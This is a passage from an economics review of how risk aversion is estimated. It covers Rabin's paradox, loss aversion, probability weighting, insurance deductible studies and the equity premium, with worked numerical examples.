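| Life satisfaction, six surveys | 1.26 |
| Feelings reported by phone, United States | About 1 |
| Value of a statistical life, United States | Below 0.5 to 1.4 |
| British guidance on weights, 2022 | 1.3 |
| American guidance on weights, 2023, since revoked | 1.4 |
| Labour supply | About 1, nearly always below 2 |

The official figures add no independent evidence, because officials took them from academic studies. But life satisfaction and labour supply are very different kinds of data, and estimates of γ from both are a little above or below 1.

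### From the value of money to risk

Hammitt, like Friedman and Savage, objects that people's choices among gambles measure how much they value money only if people are risk neutral about well-being itself, an assumption known as the Bernoulli axiom. Hammitt extends the objection to estimates from saving, since people may simply prefer a smooth path of consumption.

The objection also works in the other direction. The γ of 1.26 from satisfaction surveys is how risk averse people would be if their only reason to avoid risk were that extra money is worth less to them the more they have. They would then show almost no caution about small bets, and in Mehra and Prescott's formula stocks would need to return only about 0.16 percentage points more than bills. People in laboratories are far more cautious than that, and the actual equity premium is far larger.

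### Does γ change with wealth?

A single value near 1 could still mislead if γ varied a lot between rich and poor. In the standard portfolio model, the share of wealth a household puts in risky assets is inversely proportional to γ. As the household gets richer, this share stays the same if γ is constant, rises if γ falls (decreasing relative risk aversion), and falls if γ rises (increasing relative risk aversion).

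Samartzis and Pittis describe early studies that compared households of different wealth at one time and reached conflicting results. Data on 588 customers of an American stockbroker suggested that γ falls with wealth. Among 9,962 Canadian households, γ rose with wealth for the poorest, fell for the middle group and was constant for the richest. A study of 2,881 American households found that γ rose with wealth once it measured wealth broadly. Such comparisons assume that rich and poor households have the same utility function, but some households may be rich because they were willing to take risks.

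Following the same households over time avoids this problem. In 2008 Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel used an American panel survey and found that changes in liquid wealth had no effect on the share households held in risky assets. Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella found the same in Italy in 2011, even among households whose income had changed a great deal. These results support a constant γ, but not conclusively, because Brunnermeier and Nagel also found that households adjust their portfolios very slowly, and a share can stay steady because nobody attends to it.

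Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini used Swedish records to compare twins, who share much of their background, and found that twins with 1 percent more financial wealth had a risky share about 0.22 percent higher. If γ alone accounts for this, it falls by about 14 percent when wealth doubles. A hundredfold increase in wealth would divide γ by less than 3, so a decline of this size cannot explain a difference as large as that between estimates of 1 and 48.

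Samartzis and Pittis estimated γ from stock indices and Treasury yields. They found that, as wealth increased, γ fell in 1993–1998, stayed constant or rose in 1999–2005, and rose in 2012–2022. Investors' preferences probably don't change direction every few years, so these estimates may partly reflect market conditions.

### Curves fitted to small prizes

In Holt and Laury's fit to their laboratory data, γ rises steeply with the prize. If γ rose with wealth by the same formula, a household whose wealth doubled from $50,000 would cut its risky share by about 40 percent. The panel studies found that the risky share either didn't change or rose slightly. The rise in γ in the laboratory therefore seems to depend on the size of the prize, not on the person's wealth.

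Extending the formula is unsafe even for prizes, because very different curves can fit the same small amounts. Behrens and Murata (2026), in *Linear fractional relative risk aversion*, propose a flexible family of utility functions in which

γ(x) = (αx + β)/(ασx + 1)

γ is close to β when x is small and approaches 1/σ as x grows. It can rise, fall or stay constant in between. Behrens and Murata apply the formula to quantities of goods, not to risk. They used firms' prices and costs in eleven sectors and found that γ rises with quantity in four, falls in four and is constant in three.

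With α = 0.00784, β = 0.290 and σ = 0.249, their formula also closely matches Holt and Laury's curve over the whole range of the experiment, but the two diverge beyond it.

| Prize | γ, Holt and Laury's curve | γ, alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $20 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| $77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| $192.50 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| $346.50 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $5,000 | 11 | 3.7 |
| $50,000 | 58 | 4.0 |

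Answers from the experiment could not realistically show which curve is right, yet one implies that people are extremely cautious about large prizes, and the other gives roughly the γ from Barsky and colleagues' job gambles.

### Spending that is hard to change

γ may depend on the size of a loss even if the underlying curve is simple. Chetty and Adam Szeidl showed how in *Consumption Commitments and Risk Preferences* (2007). Much of a household's spending goes on things that are costly to change, such as its home. After a moderate loss, the household keeps the home and cuts back on everything else.

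Suppose a household has $50,000 a year and spends half on housing and half on other goods. Its utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, so γ would be 1 if it could adjust both freely. But moving costs the equivalent of $3,000 a year, so if the household loses $5,000 a year, it stays in its home and cuts other spending. The loss is 10 percent of its budget but 20 percent of its spending on other goods. The value of an extra dollar therefore rises about twice as fast as it would if the household could freely adjust its housing, and γ for small changes in the total budget is 2.

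The household moves if that leaves it better off than staying. After a loss of L thousand dollars a year, it compares

Staying: ln(25 − L) + ln 25

Moving: 2·ln[(50 − L − 3)/2]

Moving becomes better once the loss exceeds about $14,300.

| Yearly loss | What the household does | Flexible spending | Value of an extra dollar (before = 1) | γ for risks around this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | $25,000 | 1 | 2 |
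| $5,000 | Stays | $20,000 | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| $10,000 | Stays | $15,000 | 1.67 | 2.7 |
| $14,000 | Stays | $11,000 | 2.27 | 3.3 |
| $15,000 | Moves | $16,000 | 1.56 | 1.1 |
| $20,000 | Moves | $13,500 | 1.85 | 1.1 |

The last column applies to a household that considers the risk in advance. If a loss is big enough to make it move, the household knows it can spread the loss over housing and everything else, so γ returns to about 1.

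The same model can explain why people who buy insurance also buy lottery tickets. After a loss just below the threshold, an extra dollar is worth 2.3 times as much as before the loss, but after a loss just above it, only 1.5 times as much. So a household facing a certain loss of $14,300 would rather take an even chance of losing $10,000 or $18,600, although the average loss is the same. A gain of more than about $20,300 would pay for a better home, which makes large prizes more attractive.

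Some evidence suggests that housing affects investment in this way. In 2017 Chetty, Sándor and Szeidl estimated that households that spent 10 percent less on their homes, with the same total wealth, would hold a 6 percent larger share of their liquid wealth in stocks.

But the effect on γ is limited. In Barsky and colleagues' job gambles, this household would accept an even chance of doubling its income for life or losing a third of it, but would refuse if the possible loss were half. Its answers would imply a γ between 1 and 2, close to the true value of 1 and well below the survey's average of about 4. γ would rise from 1 to 48 only if 98 percent of the household's spending were fixed.

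### Costs of adjusting consumption

Choi, Jeon and Koo (2018), in *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption*, get a larger effect by assuming that a household loses some utility each time it changes its spending. When it spends more, it has to learn how to use the extra money, as a family does when it starts taking its holidays in Europe instead of the United States and has to learn how to plan the trip. When it spends less, it has to give things up, which is unpleasant.

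Such a household changes its spending only when its wealth reaches an upper or lower threshold. Between the thresholds, it invests more cautiously than it would without adjustment costs, because swings in wealth could force it to adjust. At either threshold, its portfolio matches the standard model. Applying the standard formula to its portfolio will therefore almost always give a γ above the true one.

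The model of Choi and colleagues could reconcile two sets of estimates. Households typically hold 6 to 20 percent of their wealth in stocks, which implies a γ of at least 10 in the standard model, but many studies of individual behaviour put γ between 0.7 and 2. In their model, a household whose true γ is in the lower range can look on average like one with a γ of about 10. Apparent γ is highest in calm markets, when wealth stays between the model's thresholds, whereas in habit models risk aversion peaks in downturns.

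The model may also explain why panel studies disagree about how wealth affects the share households hold in stocks. When Choi and colleagues simulated rising markets, this share increased as households became wealthier, but the link disappeared or turned slightly negative in falling or very volatile markets.

The rise in apparent γ depends on the size of the adjustment costs, and without them apparent γ equals true γ. These costs are losses of utility, which household budgets don't record, so economists have to choose values that make the model fit. The model shows that a γ between 0.7 and 2 can be consistent with cautious portfolios, but not that adjustment costs are the reason for the caution.

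### Estimates without an assumed curve

Elminejad and colleagues found that the choice of utility function and the treatment of durable goods both shift estimates of γ from consumption data. One way to avoid choosing a utility function is to find which values of γ are possible under any utility curve. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026) did this in *Bounding risk aversion* for 1,182 Dutch adults from an earlier experiment.

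Each participant made 25 choices, each time dividing a budget between payments in two equally likely cases, A and B, only one of which would occur. The prices of the two payments varied. If payments cost twice as much per euro in A as in B, the best choice makes an extra euro worth twice as much in A as in B. For someone who then chooses €20 in A and €40 in B, marginal utility halves when the amount doubles, so γ averages 1 over that range. For someone who chooses €20 in A and €80 in B, γ averages 0.5.

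Each choice gives information about the slope of the utility curve between two amounts. Demuynck and Hjertstrand combined each person's 25 choices and looked for the narrowest range of γ that a smooth, concave curve could have and still fit them. If that range is a single value, power utility fits the choices.

Participants made too many inconsistent choices for any utility curve to fit perfectly, so Demuynck and Hjertstrand allowed for errors in how participants perceived prices, and then had to choose between small errors and a narrow range.

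| Weight on a narrow range | Median lower bound on γ | Median upper bound on γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The average error was about 21 percent of the price when the fit put nearly all the weight on keeping errors small, and 28 percent when it put nearly all the weight on keeping the range of γ narrow. Requiring a constant γ therefore makes the fit only a little worse, but participants made large errors either way, and the data are not precise enough to distinguish similar curves.

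Results varied widely between participants. At a weight of 0.9, about a tenth were close to risk neutral, while the highest γ was 20 and the mean of 0.61 was about twice the median. But the typical value is near Holt and Laury's range of 0.3 to 0.5, so assuming power utility is not why laboratory estimates are low. Like estimates that use the power formula, these bounds describe utility over the payments, not over total wealth.

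### The mean-variance formula

Portfolio studies often estimate γ by dividing the premium on risky assets by the product of the risky share and the variance of returns. Conniffe and O'Neill (2012), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Variation in Reported Estimates of Risk Aversion*, object that this mean-variance formula is exact only in special cases. It holds when returns are normally distributed and absolute risk aversion is constant, or when utility is quadratic, and it is a good approximation when risks and expected returns are very small. The studies they cite that used this formula report values of γ from −142 to 11.

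The estimate is too high when extreme returns are more common than in a normal distribution. In Conniffe and O'Neill's example, based on NASDAQ, the error is 3.3 percent at γ = 2 and 41 percent at γ = 7. But they measure γ on the return, which averages 2.5 percent, rather than on the investor's wealth. If γ refers to wealth, their method gives an error of only about 0.02 percent at γ = 7. For someone who keeps all their wealth in stocks with a standard deviation of 16 percent a year, the error is larger, about 4 percent at γ = 3 and 30 percent at γ = 7.

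Returns with a long tail of large gains have the opposite effect. For power utility and lognormal wealth, the mean-variance formula gives

estimated γ = γ/[1 + (γ + 1)·v]

where v is the variance of wealth divided by the square of its average. For the same investor in stocks, a true γ of 3 would appear as about 2.8 and a true γ of 10 as about 8.

Conniffe and O'Neill suggest that skewed returns explain why the mean-variance formula returned an average γ of 1.8 in Kocherlakota's simulations, when the true value was 13.7. For their expression to produce so large a gap, the standard deviation of wealth would have to be about two thirds of its average, more than four times the figure for American stocks. So skewed returns probably explain only part of the error. The mean-variance formula can misstate γ by tens of percent when risks are large, but that is small next to the gap between estimates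 of 1 and 48.

### Small risks and smooth curves

Better utility curves help most in explaining choices about moderate and large risks. Spending commitments can raise a γ of 1 to 2 or 3 for a loss of a tenth or a fifth of income, and adjustment costs may explain why investors with a γ below 2 hold few stocks. Better curves explain much less about bets of a few dollars or a few hundred dollars, where the laboratory evidence is strongest.

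Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over a short distance. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is proportional to the square of the stake, so cutting the stake to a tenth cuts that amount to a hundredth. The table shows how much someone with $50,000 would need to stand to gain to accept a bet at even odds.

| γ | Gain needed to risk $100 | Gain needed to risk $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
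| 1 | $100.20 | $12,500 |
| 2 | $100.40 | $16,700 |
| 4 | $100.81 | $88,700 |
| 10 | $102.04 | No gain is enough |

Raising γ from 1 to 10 adds less than $2 to the gain that a person needs to accept the small bet, but it means that no gain is large enough to make them accept the large one. Letting γ vary with wealth does not help, because winning or losing $100 barely changes a person's wealth. Rabin's theorem extends this conclusion to every concave utility curve over total wealth, provided that the person refuses the small bet at all levels of wealth.

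A person whose utility curve had a corner at their current wealth would be cautious about small bets. If each dollar lost counted 10 percent more than a dollar gained, they would need to win at least $110 on a coin flip to risk losing $100, and at least $1.10 to risk losing $1. But the corner would have to move whenever their wealth changed. Adding corners all along a fixed curve doesn't work, because marginal utility would then fall as implausibly fast as in Rabin's argument. Spending commitments also create a corner, at the loss that makes a household move home, but there an extra dollar becomes more valuable as wealth rises, which encourages gambling.

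## Risk aversion that does not come from falling marginal utility

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory includes a kink in the value function that moves with a person's wealth. They called the resulting behaviour loss aversion. Economists have since proposed several other sources of risk aversion that do not depend on falling marginal utility. If these sources drive people's choices, a γ estimated from those choices measures something other than the curvature of the utility function.

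### Loss aversion

In the simplest version, people judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and multiply every loss by a constant λ (lambda):

value of a change x = x if it is a gain, λ·x if it is a loss

With λ = 2, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 has the value ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, so the person turns it down. They accept once the gain exceeds $200. They would also risk losing $10,000 at even odds for any gain above $20,000. In Rabin's argument, by contrast, a person who always turns down the $110 bet would not risk even $1,000 at those odds, however large the gain.

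Loss aversion avoids Rabin's absurdities because the amount a person would pay to avoid a bet grows only in proportion to the stake. Someone with λ = 2 would pay $25 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100, and $2.50 to avoid the same bet for $10. Someone with a smooth utility curve, γ = 2 and wealth of $50,000 would pay 20 cents to avoid the $100 bet and a fifth of a cent to avoid the $10 bet. Economists call the first kind of risk aversion first-order and the second kind second-order.

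An economist who assumed power utility over total wealth would mistake loss aversion for a high γ. Suppose a person has $50,000, a λ of 2 and constant marginal utility, so their true γ is zero. The table shows the γ the economist would infer from the smallest gain the person accepts.

| Possible loss | Gain needed at even odds | Inferred γ |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | 2,400 |
| $100 | $200 | 240 |
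| $1,000 | $2,000 | 24 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 2.5 |

Real choices roughly follow this pattern. Relative risk aversion over wealth (γ) falls from thousands for bets of a few dollars to single digits for gambles over a large part of a person's income.

Many models of investors still use a λ of 2.25, the median among 25 graduate students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.97, the median was 1.69, and 94 percent of the estimates were above 1. After adjusting for articles that reported several estimates, the average was between 1.8 and 2.1. In an earlier and much stricter collection, Lukasz Walasek and co-authors fitted one model to the original data from 17 articles and got only 1.31. Someone with a λ of 1.31 would still turn down the $110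 bet, but using that value would halve the 240 in the table.

Loss aversion also seems to be widespread. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) found it among students in all 30 countries they studied, although only one of their 28 gambles could measure it.

### Probability weighting

People may also treat a probability as larger or smaller than it is. In rank-dependent utility, a theory without a reference point, a gamble with probability p of the better outcome has the value

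w(p)·u(better) + [1 − w(p)]·u(worse)

where w is a function that turns probabilities into weights. If u is a straight line, a person turns down the $110 bet when w(½) is below 100/210, or 0.476. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives an even chance of a gain a weight of 0.42. With that weight, a person needs $138 to risk $100 and $13,800 to risk $10,000, so the caution again grows in proportion to the stake.

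The same formula gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 5.5 percent. This overweighting can lead people to buy both lottery tickets and insurance against rare losses, a combination that no concave utility curve can produce.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers. Average sensitivity to probabilities was 0.68, where 1 means that people take probabilities at face value. The average γ for gains, which measures curvature over the prize after allowing for probability weighting, was 0.33, so weighting does not eliminate the laboratory range of 0.3 to 0.5.

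It is unclear from their averages whether probability weighting alone can explain why people refuse even-odds bets. The average parameters give an even chance a weight of 0.45 in one common weighting formula, which is low enough to explain refusing the $110 bet, but 0.495 in another, which is too high. The estimates also depended on how experimenters asked the questions. For instance, choices from a list produced less curvature than single choices between two gambles.

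### Losses or probabilities?

In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They asked 77 students in Rotterdam whether they would accept an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, and 88 percent said no.

They then measured the probability that each student treated as one half, which averaged 63 percent. They offered the bet again with that chance of winning, which removes the effect of probability weighting if rank-dependent utility is correct. At 63 percent the bet is worth €3.23 on average, but 74 percent of students refused it. Prospect theory allows the weights for losses to differ from those for gains. Correcting for this put the chance of winning at about one half, and 87 percent refused that version of the bet. The students' utility over these amounts was nearly linear, and their λ was about 2.

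The last comparison changed only how the choice was described. In one version, students received some money and then chose whether to risk losing €10 of it to win €11. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing, so the final payments were the same. In the first version 78 percent of students played safe, compared with 62 percent in the second. Any theory in which only final wealth matters rules out such a difference.

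Bleichrodt and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. A majority still preferred the sure €10 when nobody could lose anything, and the experiment tested one small bet on a small group of students, mostly in finance.

In another laboratory experiment, Harrison and Swarthout (2016, *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*) found little sign of loss aversion. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices between lotteries, with prizes of up to $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students. In some of the choices, participants received money first and could then lose part of it. Most participants subtracted the loss from what they had received and judged the final payment. Rank-dependent utility described their choices best, and expected utility over the payment often did better than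 prospect theory.

The framing may explain the conflict. The Rotterdam students answered yes or no to a single bet, the format that had produced the strongest loss aversion in earlier experiments, while Harrison and Swarthout's participants compared two lotteries side by side. Prospect theory also did better when participants had earned the money they stood to lose, which matters because people outside the laboratory mostly lose their own money.

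### Judging gambles one at a time

Loss aversion produces caution about small bets only if people look at each bet separately. Suppose someone with λ = 2.25 can take an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, the bet that Samuelson's colleague declined. Its value is 100 − 112.50 = −12.50, so they refuse. Two such bets together have a quarter chance of gaining $400, a half chance of gaining $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Their combined value is 100 + 50 − 112.50 = 37.50, so the same person accepts the pair but would refuse each bet if offered them one at a time.

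Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 how strong the habit of judging choices separately can be. They asked 150 people to make two hypothetical choices and to consider both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better either way because it gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750.

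The same habit must extend to the background risks in people's lives, because a total that included them would rarely land near the corner.

### Imprecise impressions of money

Someone who wants only the highest average payoff can also act cautiously if they perceive the amounts imprecisely. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020) took this idea from research on how people perceive quantities such as brightness or the number of dots on a screen.

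In their model, the mind records an amount of money on a logarithmic scale with random noise, so it confuses $10 with $11 about as often as $100 with $110. A person who knows that an impression is unreliable does best to adjust it towards the amounts they usually meet. This makes large amounts seem smaller and small amounts seem larger. When someone compares a prize X with a sure amount C, the ratio X/C shrinks on average to

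(X/C)^b, where b = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the variance of the logarithms of the amounts the person expects, and ν² is the variance of the noise. Without noise, b is 1.

Suppose a person can choose between an even chance of €21 and a sure €10. With b = 0.9, the prize seems 1.95 times as large as the sure amount instead of 2.1 times, so a half chance of it seems worse than the sure €10. If p is the chance of winning, X the prize and C the sure amount, a person with power utility over the prize compares p·(X/C)^(1−γ) with 1, and a person with blurred impressions compares p·(X/C)^b with 1. An economist who assumed power utility would therefore estimate γ as 1 − b, here 0.1, although the person with blurred impressions values every euro equally.

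For imprecision to produce the whole laboratory range of 0.3 to 0.5, noise would have to make up 30 to 50 percent of the total variance, which seems a lot for numbers printed on a page. Khaw and colleagues argue that the model has the further advantage of explaining why people choose differently when they face the same gamble twice.

In this simple form, apparent γ does not change with the stakes, which conflicts with Holt and Laury's results. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for a lottery. The size of the prize affected both the sign of the risk premium and its size relative to the lottery's average payoff. They again attributed every departure from risk neutrality to noise.

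### Riskless problems that look like gambles

If caution comes from the difficulty of evaluating a gamble, it should also appear in equally difficult problems without risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. A "mirror" of it paid the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain, so anyone who valued it at less was making a mistake.

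The 184 people in the main experiment valued lotteries and mirrors in much the same way. They undervalued large chances of a gain and overvalued small ones, and this pattern was about 97 percent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who valued lotteries far from their average payoff tended to do the same with mirrors, with a correlation above 0.6. Among university students paid five times as much, loss aversion was only about half as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Oprea concluded that many choices economists attribute to a dislike of risk are mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

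Participants may not have understood that the mirrors were riskless. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) found that 75 percent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that this result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained strong. Oprea also pointed out that people were corrected as they answered the questions, so an early error did not mean someone was still confused later.

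A much larger set of experiments supports the critics on small bets. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. In some versions, the researchers stressed on every riskless task that it contained no risk. They also checked which tasks each person had understood. With either method, people who were not confused stayed cautious about small gambles but showed far less of the same pattern in riskless tasks.

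Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, raises a different objection. Kahneman and Tversky derived loss aversion from general principles of perception and never claimed it occurs only with risk. Finding it in riskless problems would therefore help to explain loss aversion rather than replace it. The dispute matters for policy, since a government might want to correct a mistake but respect a preference. It matters less for γ, because neither reading attributes the caution to falling marginal utility.

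### Insurance deductibles

Insurance choices are evidence of how people treat risk when their own money is at stake. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, and a customer can usually lower it by paying a higher premium. Cohen and Einav's 2007 study covered more than 100,000 Israeli drivers, and Justin Sydnor's 2010 study covered 50,000 American home insurance policies. The approximate figures for typical customers are below.

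| | Israeli car insurance | American home insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra premium per year | $55 | $100 |
| Cut in the deductible | $182 | $500 |
| Claims per year | 0.245 | 0.04 |
| Average saving per year | $45 | $20 |
| Share who paid for a lower deductible | 18% | 83% |

The American homeowners paid about five times the expected value of the extra cover. With power utility over total wealth, someone with $50,000 would need a γ of about 116 to pay that much, and someone with $500,000 would need almost 1,200.

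Cohen and Einav's estimates vary widely between people. Measured against annual income, the median γ was only 0.37, because most drivers declined extra cover that cost slightly more than it was worth. A minority of very cautious drivers raised the average to 97.

Loss aversion alone cannot explain the homeowners' choices, because the premium and the deductible are both losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Probability weighting explains them better. In 2013, Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari, Ted O'Donoghue and Joshua Teitelbaum fitted a model with a utility curve and probability weights to the deductible choices of 4,170 American households. The households acted as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8 percent, a 5 percent chance 11 percent, and a 10 percent chance 16 percent.

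On that scale a 4 percent chance counts as about 10 percent, so the lower home deductible seems worth $50 a year. The γ that justifies paying $100 at a wealth of $50,000 then falls from 116 to about 53. If people also treat the premium as an ordinary purchase and only the deductible as a loss, then with λ = 2 the lower deductible seems worth 2 × 0.10 × $500 = $100. That equals its price, so no curvature is needed.

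Probability weights and mistaken beliefs look the same in such data. A household that thinks it will make a claim once every ten years, when the true rate is once every 25, makes the same choice as one that knows the odds and overweights them. Barseghyan and co-authors therefore used the neutral term "probability distortions".

### Investors who check too often

In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler proposed myopic loss aversion, a combination of loss aversion and one-at-a-time judgement, to explain the equity premium. In their account, investors care about gains and losses on the portfolio itself and evaluate them at regular intervals, even when saving for a distant retirement.

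How often an investor checks returns matters because stocks beat bills on average but often fall behind over short periods. With Mehra and Prescott's annual premium of 6.18 percentage points, a standard deviation of 16.5 percent and normally distributed returns, stocks fall behind in about 46 percent of months, 35 percent of years and 12 percent of ten-year periods. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains (λ = 2.25) and there is no curvature, the gains outweigh the losses only if the investor checks less often than about every nine months.

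Benartzi and Thaler used American returns from 1926 to 1990 and all of Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters. They found that stocks and bonds were equally attractive to an investor who evaluated them about once a year, which seems natural for people who file tax returns and receive annual statements. An investor who evaluated them only every 20 years would need a premium of 1.4 percentage points, compared with the actual 6.5.

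This explanation does not need a high γ or depend on how little national consumption varies, because the investor's satisfaction comes directly from the returns. But the yearly interval is an assumption that makes the model fit. Experiments on the underlying idea have had mixed results. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters gave people a repeated bet with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times as much. People who decided every round bet about half their money, while those who decided for three rounds at a time bet about two thirds. John Beshears and co-authors later let people invest in real mutual funds over a year. Showing returns less often or for the whole portfolio at once did not make them take more risk.

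### The same people in different markets

If γ described a person's utility curve, one value should fit all of that person's decisions about money. People's choices in laboratory tasks often fail this test, and two studies applied it to decisions with larger consequences.

In a 2011 paper, Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Teitelbaum examined the deductibles that 702 American households had chosen for car collisions, other car damage and their homes. Each choice, together with the household's premiums and predicted claim rate, implies an interval for γ. The three intervals had a value in common for only 23 percent of households. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars, although a dollar lost on either reduces their wealth by the same amount.

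In 2012, Einav, Amy Finkelstein, Iuliana Pascu and Mark Cullen asked the less demanding question of whether people who chose more cover than their colleagues in one area also did so in others. They studied nearly 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose among several levels of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance and also decided how to invest their pension savings.

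Einav and co-authors found that employees' attitudes to risk were consistent to some extent across their insurance and pension choices. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice better than detailed demographic data did. The link between insurance choices and the share of pension savings in risky assets was much weaker, though it was stronger among employees who seemed to know more about finance. In a simple model fitted to the choices, at most 30 percent of employees made six decisions that were all consistent with a single level of risk aversion.

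The two results are compatible because some people are generally more cautious than others, but how cautious each person is also depends on the kind of decision. An economist who measures γ from home insurance can probably predict who will buy more dental cover, but not how much of their pension those people will put into stocks.

### Calibration problems in rival theories

Replacing expected utility does not automatically remove Rabin's problem. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, first strengthened his result by showing that it holds even if a person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever their wealth is within a $20,000 range must, at the bottom of that range, also turn down an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million.

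They then proved similar results for many rival theories in which people judge gambles by final wealth. In these theories the utility curve can change with the gamble, but near any given gamble each theory behaves almost like expected utility with a smooth curve. If the risk aversion of that curve rises or falls in a regular way as the gambles improve, refusals of small bets at different wealth levels add up as they do in Rabin's argument.

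The proof does not apply to theories with corners. Safra and Segal give the example of disappointment aversion, in which people dislike outcomes that fall below the gamble's certainty equivalent. Under one version, a person rejects an even-odds bet to lose $100 or gain anything under $200, but accepts any even-odds bet whose gain is more than twice the loss. The proof also does not apply to rank-dependent utility. The absurdity therefore comes from smoothness, which expected utility shares with many of its competitors.

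Theories that explain risk aversion with a kink in the utility curve also have calibration problems. In 2013, Cox and colleagues tested a second kind of bet, for which repeatedly refusing small gambles implies absurd probability weights rather than an absurd utility curve. With linear utility and no probability weighting, a theory would need a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) between 3 and 5 to fit the choices of their various groups of participants, well above the average estimate of about 2. Adding some curvature and probability weighting lowers the required λ.

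The reference point is a further weakness because, as Safra and Segal note, a theory of gains and losses needs a rule that fixes it. As the sure amount rose, the Danish adults' caution held steady while that of the students in Georgia fell. An economist who picks the reference point after seeing the answers can fit both results, but would not have predicted either.

Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they had recently expected. Under this rule, a customer who expected to pay an insurance premium does not feel it as a loss. The rule also makes the theory testable, and Barseghyan and co-authors tested it on their 4,170 households. Loss aversion of this kind could not explain the deductible choices unless the households also distorted probabilities.
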